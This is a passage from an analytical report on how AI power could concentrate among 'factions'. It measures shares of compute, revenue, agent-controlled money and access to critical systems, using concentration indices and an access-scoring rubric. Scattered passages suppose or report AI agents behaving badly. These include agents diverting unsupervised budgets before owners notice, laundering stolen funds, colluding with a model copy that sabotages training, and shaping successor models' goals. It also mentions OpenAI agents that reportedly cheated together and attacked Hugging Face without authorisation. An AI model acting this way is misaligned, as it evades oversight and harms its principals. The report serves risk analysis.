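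The leading models also change within weeks. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed Tencent's Hy4 first on 9 September and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna first six days later. By late October, a DeepSeek model released that month had overtaken both. On Vercel's gateway, models added in the previous six months processed 81 percent of July's tokens. Three-quarters of the larger customers there moved at least a tenth of their work to different models in a single month.

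This matters most if agents that run on the same weights count as one faction. A business then moves its agents to another faction whenever it switches models in its settings, and a faction's size depends on recent prices. A developer's share is steadier than a single model's but can still change fast. Google's share on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1 percent to a quarter.

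### Many products, few models

Most people know agents by their product names, which hide how few models the agents run on. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 general-purpose agents on the market at the end of 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept those that could carry out complex tasks with little supervision, were open to the public, and were either popular or from a large or prominent company.

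Only the leading American labs and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the other products relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Nine of the 30 products, mainly those for businesses, let the customer choose among models from several developers.

The list of products on the AI Agent Index website makes it possible to count this population in different ways, giving each product equal weight. By product, the effective number is 30. Grouping the products by the company that sells them leaves 22 companies, of which OpenAI has five products, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each. The effective number is then:

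30² ÷ (5² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 18 × 1²) = 900 ÷ 60 = 15

Counting by base model requires an assumption about which models 15 of the 30 products use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell ten of the products, and Chinese developers with their own models sell five. The other 15 run mostly on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but the split among the three is uncertain, and some products use more than one. If the totals for the three families are as even as possible, they are 9, 8 and 8, and the effective number is 900 ÷ 214, or 4.2. If all 15 use GPT, it is 900 ÷ 418, or 2.2. Counting by the developer of the base model gives the same results, because each family has one developer.

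The right-hand column gives a similar comparison weighted by tokens, based on OpenRouter data from mid-September 2026. It includes only the ten largest products and the ten largest models, so the true effective numbers are higher.

| Counted by | AI Agent Index, 30 products with equal weight | OpenRouter's top tens, weighted by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent product | 30 | 5.3 |
| Company selling the product | 15 | – |
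| Version of the model | – | 7.6 |
| Developer of the model | 2.2–4.2 | 5.1 |

On OpenRouter, products are more concentrated than models. One open-source agent, Hermes Agent, accounted for 35 percent of the tokens used by the top ten products, and its users can run it on any model. Large workloads on Vercel's gateway use more than 30 models on average, according to the company's *AI Gateway production index*. Because one product can use many models and several products can share one, a product's name is a poor guide to which model an agent runs on.

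The Index also gives ChatGPT the same weight as a product with a tiny fraction of its users. Weighting by use would probably greatly reduce the effective number of products. It might change the number of base models less, since that is already small.

### Double counting and hidden use

Adding up published token totals would count much of the same work more than once. When a coding product sends a request to Gemini through OpenRouter, the product's maker, OpenRouter and Google can each include its tokens in their figures. Google's total for all its services already includes its API traffic, so adding the two would count that traffic twice.

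Rereading also inflates the totals. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and writes 1,000 tokens at each of ten steps. It handles only 30,000 tokens of distinct text, but because it rereads everything at each step, the provider records 245,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output. A new agent that does the same job in shorter steps could double the token count. Output tokens are a safer measure than totals for comparing models, though few companies publish them separately.

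Forecasts that count agents but not their working time deserve even more caution, particularly when they come from companies that sell agents. A billion agents that each work one minute a day are equivalent to about 700,000 running continuously, so a forecast of billions could come true with fewer agents at work at any moment than the 3.2 million estimated for early 2026.

The largest gap in the data is private use. OpenRouter leaves out requests that customers keep private, and the Index leaves out agents that companies build only for their own staff. Occasional disclosures suggest this use is large. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If agents used nearly all of those tokens at 910 a second each, Meta had about 25,000 agents running at any moment, or one for every three or four employees.

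AI developers' own agents are even harder to observe from outside, and they may matter out of proportion to their number because they can run on models that nobody else can use yet. The OpenAI agents that cheated together in July 2026 were running inside the company and would not have appeared in any gateway's statistics. Such agents often share both a model and a principal, so they are likely to count as one faction whether an agent's side depends on its weights or its principal.

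## Measuring shares of money

An agent that earns Anthropic $1,000 in fees cannot spend any of it. The fees belong to the developer, and the agent controls only what its principal lets it use or what it obtains by other means. An analyst therefore has to keep three amounts apart:

- developer revenue, which customers pay to use models;
- delegated money, which an agent may spend or invest for its principal while a person approves each use;
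- unsupervised money, which an agent can use without a person approving each payment.

Only delegated money and unsupervised money are resources of the agents themselves. Developer revenue mainly measures how much people will pay for each company's models, but it is by far the largest and best documented of the three.

### What developers earn

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and soon added its third-quarter results to the filing. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so ranking the two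 companies by revenue gives a different order from ranking them by compute.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only what the cloud company passes on, as You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number*. If the cloud company kept $20 of a $100 purchase, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. This accounts for only part of Anthropic's lead. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was reportedly earning at a rate of $65 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion, a gap of $25 billion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) puts the adjusted gap at roughly $19 billion to $21 billion.

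Google is harder to place because its chief executive, Pichai, gave token counts and growth rates in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) but no revenue for its models. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is more than Anthropic's total, but it covers all of Google's cloud services, not only its models.

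The most complete breakdown is Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, which estimates that AI models brought in $20.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share of revenue | Monthly users (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31.4% | 65 |
| OpenAI | 29.0% | 900 |
| Google | 12.1% | 750 |
| Microsoft | 7.2% | 100 |
| Tencent | 4.8% | 114 |
| Baidu | 3.6% | 200 |
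| Alibaba | 2.9% | 300 |
| Meta | 1.4% | 1,000 |
| SpaceX (Grok) | 1.4% | 66 |
| Perplexity | 1.0% | 45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.2% | 140 |
| ByteDance | 0.1% | 300 |
| Others | 4.8% | 80 |

Leaving out the others, which could add at most 23 points, the HHI for revenue is:

31.4² + 29.0² + 12.1² + 7.2² + 4.8² + 3.6² + 2.9² + 2 × 1.4² + 1.0² + 0.2² + 0.1² ≈ 2,075

The effective number is 4.8. Counting users instead of money raises it to 6.2 and changes the ranking a lot. Meta moves from joint eighth to first, and Anthropic's share falls from almost a third to less than 2 percent.

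Anthropic's filing casts doubt on its first place in the first quarter. Counterpoint's share implies that Anthropic had revenue of $6.5 billion. But Anthropic's revenue grew about 144 percent to reach $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so its first-quarter revenue was about $4.8 billion. Using that figure in Counterpoint's breakdown, with nothing else changed, gives OpenAI 32 percent and Anthropic 25 percent. The effective number rises only to 5.2.

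### An estimate for the third quarter

The size of the whole market allows a rough update. Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimated that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, or $50 billion a quarter. Anthropic's $17 billion would then be 34 percent of the market and OpenAI's $10 billion would be 20 percent.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. At that ratio, the six firms earned about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, or 5 percent of the market. In Counterpoint's figures for the first quarter, the five Chinese companies listed earned 19 percent as much as the two American companies. The American companies have grown rapidly since then, which could explain part of the difference.

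The remaining 41 percent or so of the market belongs to Google, Microsoft and everyone else, including companies that sell products built on other developers' models. The effective number would be 3.1 if one company held all of this remainder and 6.4 if countless small companies split it. Google and Microsoft are both large, but neither is close to holding all of it, so the effective number is most likely between 5 and 6.

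Such figures depend heavily on which market is measured. Anthropic and OpenAI together have 54 percent in this estimate but 89 percent in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, which compares only startups and so leaves out Google, Microsoft and the large Chinese technology companies.

### Why revenue is a poor guide to factions

If principals decide which side their agents take, Anthropic's revenue might measure what thousands of separate factions spend on one supplier, and an analyst should not credit it to a single faction. Anthropic reports more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months.

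If AIs are grouped by their weights, the analyst needs to know which model did the work, and a seller's revenue may not show this. Microsoft's Copilot assistant can automatically choose a model for each task, and 90 percent of Copilot queries used this mode in the third quarter of 2026 (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). If OpenAI's models had done all the work behind Microsoft's 7.2 percent of revenue in Counterpoint's breakdown, combining the two companies would add 2 × 29.0 × 7.2 = 418 points to the HHI and lower the effective number from 4.8 to 4.0.

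Revenue also leaves out free use. DeepSeek earned 0.2 percent of the revenue in early 2026, yet by that summer its models handled about a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. Part of the reason is that people can use its open-weight models without paying DeepSeek. Pichai reported more than 900 million downloads of Google's open-weight Gemma models, which are small enough to run on a personal device and earn no fee per token. Many Chinese companies give away their models or sell access cheaply, and make their money from cloud services and contracts for whole projects, according to The Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*. Counting only payments for models therefore leaves out much of what these models earn for their developers.

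A price change can alter revenue even if agents do the same amount of work. Nolan reports that Anthropic's price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Revenue also differs from the money a developer is free to spend. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue. Its reserves are a better measure of what it could spend in a crisis. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Whoever controls the company would decide how to use that money.

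### What agents buy for people

AI agents still make very few purchases. On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*).

Three days later, American shoppers spent $15.6 billion online, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). If agents placed the same share of those orders, and their orders were of average size, they spent about $2.5 million. Shoppers spent that much every nine seconds during the evening peak. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than a hundred times that amount on an average day.

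Forecasts of "AI-driven" sales are much larger. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) reports a forecast of $75.8 billion for the week around Black Friday. Salesforce sells AI agents to retailers, and its forecast is compatible with Manic's figure only if people place nearly all of the orders themselves. Influence over what people buy may be valuable, but it doesn't give an agent money to spend on other things.

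Meta's Muse placed 53 percent of AI agents' orders in data from the fraud-prevention company Forter, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). The effective number must therefore be between 2.0, if a single rival placed all the other orders, and 3.6, if very many rivals split them. Meta earned only 1.4 percent of model revenue in early 2026, so the developer with the most revenue need not be the one whose agents place the most orders. Forter's data may not represent all shops, and the total number of orders is so small that one popular new feature could change the shares.

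Agents may handle far more purchases in China. Alipay, a payment company, announced 120 million transactions through its AI Pay service in one week of February 2026. Customers can use it to order food and drinks by chatting with Alibaba's Qwen app. Even at an average of $1 each, those transactions would total $120 million. But Caixin Global's *AI Agents Ignite Global Battle for the Future of Payments* (2026) reports that a person usually authenticates the final payment and that fully autonomous payments remain rare. So most of this money is delegated, and the agent can misuse it only if the customer approves a bad purchase.

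Some services are dropping user approval for small payments. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* describes a system in which users control the budget and agents can then make small payments without asking each time. The whole budget is then unsupervised money. If an agent may spend $50 a day and its owner checks the account once a month, the agent could divert about $1,500 before anyone noticed.

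### Payments that nobody approves

The best public record of unsupervised payments comes from x402, a system that lets software pay for things online. The name refers to a web status code, 402, that engineers reserved for payments in the 1990s. Card fees made very small payments uneconomic, so the code went largely unused until some blockchains became cheap enough. A payment works like this:

1. A program asks a website for something, such as a set of market data.
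2. The website replies with a price.
3. The program repeats its request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay.
4. An intermediary checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain.

No person has to approve any of these steps, but CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that many payments still stall because the agent's wallet, the account that holds its cryptocurrency, requires a person's approval. The wallet's owner can limit how much the agent can spend by putting little money in it.

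An ordinary script can make the same payments as an AI agent and leave an identical blockchain record. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, tried to separate the two. Hodge first removed payments that people made to themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then applied two tests. The looser test counted any payer that made small payments of varying size as an agent, because Hodge assumed a script would keep paying the same price. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller.

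| x402 payments, May 2025 to September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All payments | $52.7 million |
| After removing likely tests and self-payments | $25.6 million |
| Possibly from agents (looser test) | $1.9 million |
| Probably from agents (stricter test) | $150,000 |

The assumption about prices may exclude real agents that buy one service repeatedly. But even the looser total averages about $120,000 a month, and Hodge puts agents' recent spending at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $9 billion a month in the third quarter, which is 75,000 times the looser total and roughly a million times Hodge's estimate.

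Other estimates of x402's size differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives $15 million up to April 2026, after excluding test payments and sham trades. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that launched x402, reported $50 million around the same time, according to TFTC. OpenZeppelin (2026) gives $24 million for one 30-day period, about 20 times the $1.19 million that CryptoSlate reports for May 2026. The blockchain data company Dune found daily payments of $30,000 to $50,000, which fits the lower monthly figure. But even OpenZeppelin's figure is less than 0.3 percent of what the two developers earn in a month.

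Payments in this small economy are more concentrated than a count of wallets would suggest. Coinbase reported about 69,000 active agents, but Dune found that two platforms, Virtuals Protocol and Dexter, accounted for most of the recent payments. The records don't show which model controls a wallet. Owners can declare that an agent's wallet is theirs, but most don't, and nobody checks the declarations, so analysts can't sort the payments by model or by owner.

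Payment totals also show little about how much money agents hold. A wallet that holds $1 million but never pays anyone would add nothing to them. Trading volume is more likely to overstate the money agents hold. An agent that starts with $10,000 and buys and sells its whole portfolio 50 times a day would generate $1 million of daily volume, though it never controls more than about $10,000. A better measure is the money the agent can invest, including anything it may borrow. The analyst also needs to know whether the agent's owner can withdraw the money or stop the trades. Trading volume doesn't show any of this, or whether an AI agent or an older program with fixed rules chose each trade.

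Stolen money could change the estimate suddenly. A single $2 million theft would give an agent more than all the x402 payments that Hodge's looser test attributed to agents over 16 months. A blockchain might record the transfer without showing that an AI controlled the receiving wallet. If the agent then paid the money to a human accomplice or moved it through a company, it could look like ordinary business income. The recorded payments are therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the money agents control.

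## Measuring access to power

One bank agent that can release payments may have more power than ten thousand agents that answer a retailer's customers. The retailer's agents use far more compute, but most of them can do nothing worse than give a bad answer. Neither compute nor money determines which accounts, orders and machines an agent can reach, so access needs its own measure.

Access also includes what an agent can do without permission. For example, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without authorisation. But an analyst can start with permissions, because they are easier to record than abilities.

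### A simple score

Four questions are enough for a rough score, with one to three points for each answer.

| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system control? | One team's routine work | An organisation's important money, data or systems | Systems on which many lives or much of an economy depend |
| Does the agent act or only advise? | It only advises | It acts in some matters | It acts in most matters |
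| Does a person approve each act or piece of advice? | Yes | Only large or unusual ones | No |
| How fast could its principal replace it? | Within weeks | Within months | A year or more |

Approval counts only if the person has the time and information to refuse. An officer who approves 300 recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is hardly better than no approval. Replacement means handing the work to people or to agents from another faction. If Claude's goals stay the same from one version to the next, upgrading does not count as replacement.

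The points give two scores:

immediate access = control × action × approval

lasting access = immediate access × replacement

Immediate access runs from 1 to 27 and better indicates what an agent could do in a sudden attack. Lasting access runs from 1 to 81 and matters more for bargaining, because a principal who cannot replace an agent may have to put up with it. Multiplying the factors keeps the score low when an agent has great freedom but controls nothing important.

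The scores can only rank deployments. An agent with 18 points isn't three times as powerful as one with 6, so an analyst can't convert the points into percentage shares or calculate an HHI from them.

### Armed forces

The US military's use of AI is unusually well documented because of a lawsuit by The Intercept and the military's public quarrel with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX), according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the military's classified networks.

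At first the Pentagon depended on Claude alone for this work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called that a mistake in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said the military should have several models because the leading one may change every month.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic wanted guarantees that Claude would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. Around the start of March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its own staff to remove Claude from national security systems.

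Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. That ruling also supports restrictions that bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

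Michael estimated on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude, but getting that far took more than six months, even with a direct order and rival suppliers under contract. Claude gets two points on the fourth question.

The other questions are harder to answer for classified systems. Claude's immediate access score ranged from 3, if it only advised and people checked everything, to 27, if it acted freely. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the public record doesn't show which end is closer to the truth.

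The Pentagon's unclassified service, GenAI.mil, is easier to score. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok followed in August 2026. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. More than 2 million of them used it in one week of September, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

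Those users mostly chat with the models about documents, plans and travel forms. The information is sensitive, so control gets two points. The models mainly give advice, and a person normally reads the answer before using it, so the next two questions get one point each. Immediate access is then 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Lasting access is also 2, because if the military drops one developer's models, it can use those of two others already on the platform.

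The score could rise quickly. One official complained to Vincent in September that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. But the platform's task force had trained sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, so the limits may differ between users. If agents on GenAI.mil acted in most matters and people approved only unusual actions, immediate access would be 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

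By September 2026 the US military was using three developers' models for unclassified work. It was using at least two (OpenAI's and SpaceX's) in Maven, Palantir software that supports intelligence and targeting. Most other armed forces disclose much less.

Models from three developers could still form one faction. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". If all three developers' models obey military orders without question, the Pentagon decides which side they take, and having three suppliers protects it mainly against technical failure and commercial pressure.

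### Banks and infrastructure

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's investigation found the attackers had used Binance's internal AI tools on their way to its wallet system. The theft was more than 3,000 times as large as all the x402 payments that Hodge's looser test attributed to agents over 16 months. Yet an AI tool used only by one company's staff would hardly show up in worldwide statistics on compute or tokens.

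The tool scores two for control, since it led towards one organisation's most important assets, and three for approval, because evidently nobody stopped it in time. It is less clear how much the tool did by itself, so its immediate access was 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 if it only supplied information, and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 if it acted in most matters. Either score is well above that of GenAI.mil, even though GenAI.mil has millions of users.

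Replacing the tool was comparatively easy. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance had rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials by early November. It had also replaced 98 percent of the missing token assets by the end of October. Lasting access was therefore no higher than immediate access, but that did not prevent the theft.

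The case suggests that a faction could gain access by hijacking someone else's agent, without owning chips or winning contracts. It is not evidence that an AI had goals of its own, because people planned the theft. The attackers might also have found another way in without the AI tool. Ori Segal, the security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

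Banks, payment networks and power companies rarely disclose which models they use, so there is no reliable count of the developers that supply them. Many business products, including nine of the 30 in the AI Agent Index, let customers choose among several developers' models, and a large bank could easily use three or more. The number of suppliers may matter less than whose model runs the agents that can move money. For example, a bank might use five developers' models to summarise documents but only one developer's to approve transfers.

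In infrastructure, a small change in a model's permissions can greatly change its access to power. Suppose a model forecasts demand for an electricity grid, and engineers check each forecast before acting on it. Its immediate access is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. If the operator lets the same model switch power lines without approval, its immediate access rises to 27, although the model needs hardly any more compute.

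### Inside the AI developers

Models now write most of the code at the leading AI developers. This gives them access to the software that trains, tests and monitors later models. A flaw an agent introduced there could reach every customer of the next model. The agent could also influence that model's goals, which is one way Hubinger's early systems might pass on their alignment to their successors.

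OpenAI's research agents get three points for control because their work affects products with hundreds of millions of users. They get a separate score of three because they write and run code themselves. People directed the research and reviewed some of the results, but they could not have approved every step because the agents worked about three times as many hours as the people did. That suggests two points for approval. Immediate access is then 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

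OpenAI could go back to one of its own older models within days, but that model might belong to the same faction. Using a competitor's model would mean showing the competitor valuable code, and going back to human programmers would take time. Two points for replacement seem reasonable, which gives a lasting score of 36.

Other leading developers have the same reasons to rely mainly on their own models. So although the industry as a whole uses several developers' models for this work, each company usually uses only its own. If copies of a model share goals, an agent that notices another agent sabotaging a training run may side with the saboteur. A company could reduce this danger by having a rival's model check the work, though it would have to trust the rival with its secrets.

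Competition may push developers to remove human approval. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic argues in the filing that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Agent use at OpenAI has recently been doubling about every month, so people will probably be able to check a shrinking share of the agents' work.

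### Who directs the developers

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can change the model behind thousands of deployments at once. If agents follow their developer, the people who control the company have indirect access to every institution that uses its models. About 25 people formally control the four companies with Pentagon contracts.

| Company | Who elects the board | People |
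|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trustees elect four of seven directors; the seven co-founders can elect the other three | 11 |
| OpenAI | The directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation elect all of them | 11 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half of the votes | 2 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 1 |

These companies' AI divisions used about 32 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

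Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its filing of October 2026 gives the co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything except the trust's directors, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

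Investors get very little control over Anthropic for their money. They paid $93.5 billion for shares in its public offering, which the company completed in November (Anthropic, 2026), but holders of shares of this kind can never have more than 49.9 percent of the votes between them. Even Amazon and Google, which could cut off much of the company's compute, hold shares with no vote on ordinary matters.

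The trust's control is also less secure than it appears from its four seats. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. loops (2026), a writer on LessWrong, notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

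OpenAI's Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, even though it owns only 26 percent of the shares. It would keep this power even if it sold them all, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. But the two boards are nearly the same. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company.

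The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety standards. Otherwise the decision falls to chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. It is less clear who has the final word on releases at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who found no explicit rule that such decisions go to the board.

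Control at SpaceX is simpler. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shares in one class carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk controls that class and has enough votes overall to choose the remaining directors too.

Legal control may fail in a crisis. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressured the board, and four days later Altman was back. Most of the directors who had backed the dismissal soon left. To judge whom a developer would obey, an analyst has to consider its staff, investors and suppliers as well as its shareholders' votes.

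### Whether access follows compute and money

There is some reason to expect developers with more compute to have more access to power, because important institutions want the best models and training those takes a lot of compute. All four developers that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 were among the five American developers in Epoch AI's ranking of compute users at the end of that year, and the fifth was Meta.

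But compute and money did not determine which models the military used next. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had the highest revenue of any AI developer known to report it. It took in $200 million, the maximum value of its contract, in just over a day, yet the military was removing its models at the time. SpaceX's Grok had brought in 1.4 percent of the industry's model revenue early in the year, and by then it was on both GenAI.mil and Maven. Large resources may qualify a developer for sensitive work, while who gets it depends on law, politics and trust. Four contracts in one country are too few to show how common this is.

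The size of a deployment is no better a guide to its access:

| Deployment | Size | Immediate access | Lasting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models on GenAI.mil | Over 2 million users in a week | 2 | 2 |
| Binance's internal AI tools | One company's staff | 6–18 | 6–18 |
| OpenAI's research agents | About one running per researcher | 18 | 36 |

Access can also be used to get money and compute. The sum stolen from Binance would cover five months of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX for data-centre capacity. Thieves would struggle to spend it on compute, since a large cloud company would ask where the money came from. An AI that gained control of a legitimate company's accounts might find it easier to buy compute.

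To find out how closely the three measures are related, researchers would need a list of perhaps a few hundred critical systems, chosen without regard to which AI they use. For each system the list should record:

- the model and version that each agent runs on, and who can change them;
- what the agent can read, change, spend or switch off;
- how often people refuse what it proposes, and how long they take to decide;
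- how long a switch to another faction's model took in a practice run.

Researchers could then calculate the share of critical systems in which each faction has an immediate score of, say, 12 or more, and compare that share with the faction's shares of compute and money. The factions' access shares can add up to more than 100 percent because several factions may have agents in the same system.

Governments already collect some of this information. American civilian agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, but the Pentagon is exempt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, requires banks to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers and give them to regulators. These registers don't show what each agent is allowed to do, so regulators would have to collect that information too. They would have good reason to publish only totals,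 since a full list of agents with dangerous permissions would help anyone who wanted to hijack one.

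## What will concentrate or spread AI power

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) attributes 69 percent of generative AI spending at the end of 2023 to OpenAI's models, including spending on Microsoft products that ran on them. By early 2026, Counterpoint Research put OpenAI and Microsoft's combined share at 36 percent, and Anthropic, which the 2023 figures had counted among "others", was one of the two largest sellers. Shares can change that much in little more than two years, so a projection to 2030 has to start from what causes them to change.

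### Training costs and scarce chips

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Training Google's Gemini Ultra took about $130 million of compute in 2023, while running a finished model or adapting it to a new job costs far less. If a model costs $1 billion to train, the training cost per customer is $1,000 with a million customers but only $10 with 100 million. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so the developer can spread the cost over many industries.

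These economies of scale limit how many leading developers a market can support:

number of developers = yearly revenue × fraction left after running costs ÷ yearly cost of keeping up

If customers spend $200 billion a year on AI, roughly Exponential View's estimate for August 2026, and half is left after running costs, developers have $100 billion a year to spend on keeping up. If each developer must spend $25 billion a year to keep up, about what Anthropic's recent spending on research and training implies, the market can support 200 × 0.5 ÷ 25 = 4 developers. More could survive, because investors may cover losses for years and Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income.

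If the cost of keeping up grows faster than revenue, the number of leading developers will shrink. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would grow faster. Since then, revenue seems to have grown faster. Leading developers' revenues have grown about fivefold a year, while You finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If revenue growth fell below those rates, the weaker developers would run out of money first.

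Social networks and other digital platforms competed fiercely for years until only one or two were left. AI models lack one of the causes of that concentration, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. The market was also open to newcomers in 2024, when xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents out one of its largest data centres to Anthropic.

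Chip shortages help whoever can pay in advance. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Smaller developers then pay more for whatever capacity is left. A glut would reverse this. Epoch AI reported in June that the hyperscalers were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If demand then fell short of their expectations, they would have a lot of chips to rent out cheaply.

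### Epoch AI's extrapolation

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept outgrowing the rest of the industry. Suppose that they start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

Their share reaches 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five.

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The formula passes 100 percent after 5.6 years, so the two growth rates have to converge before then. The fourfold rate comes mainly from OpenAI's figures for two years, which is too short a period to establish a trend. Other companies have also reserved much of the remaining compute in long contracts.

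The largest obstacle is money. Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's investment in AI to more than double every year, even though chips are getting cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

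Newer data change the inputs. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's total will eventually grow at the same rate. The result is very sensitive to such changes:

| Yearly growth of the two companies' compute | Yearly growth of the world's compute | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
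|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 3× | 3× | never | never |

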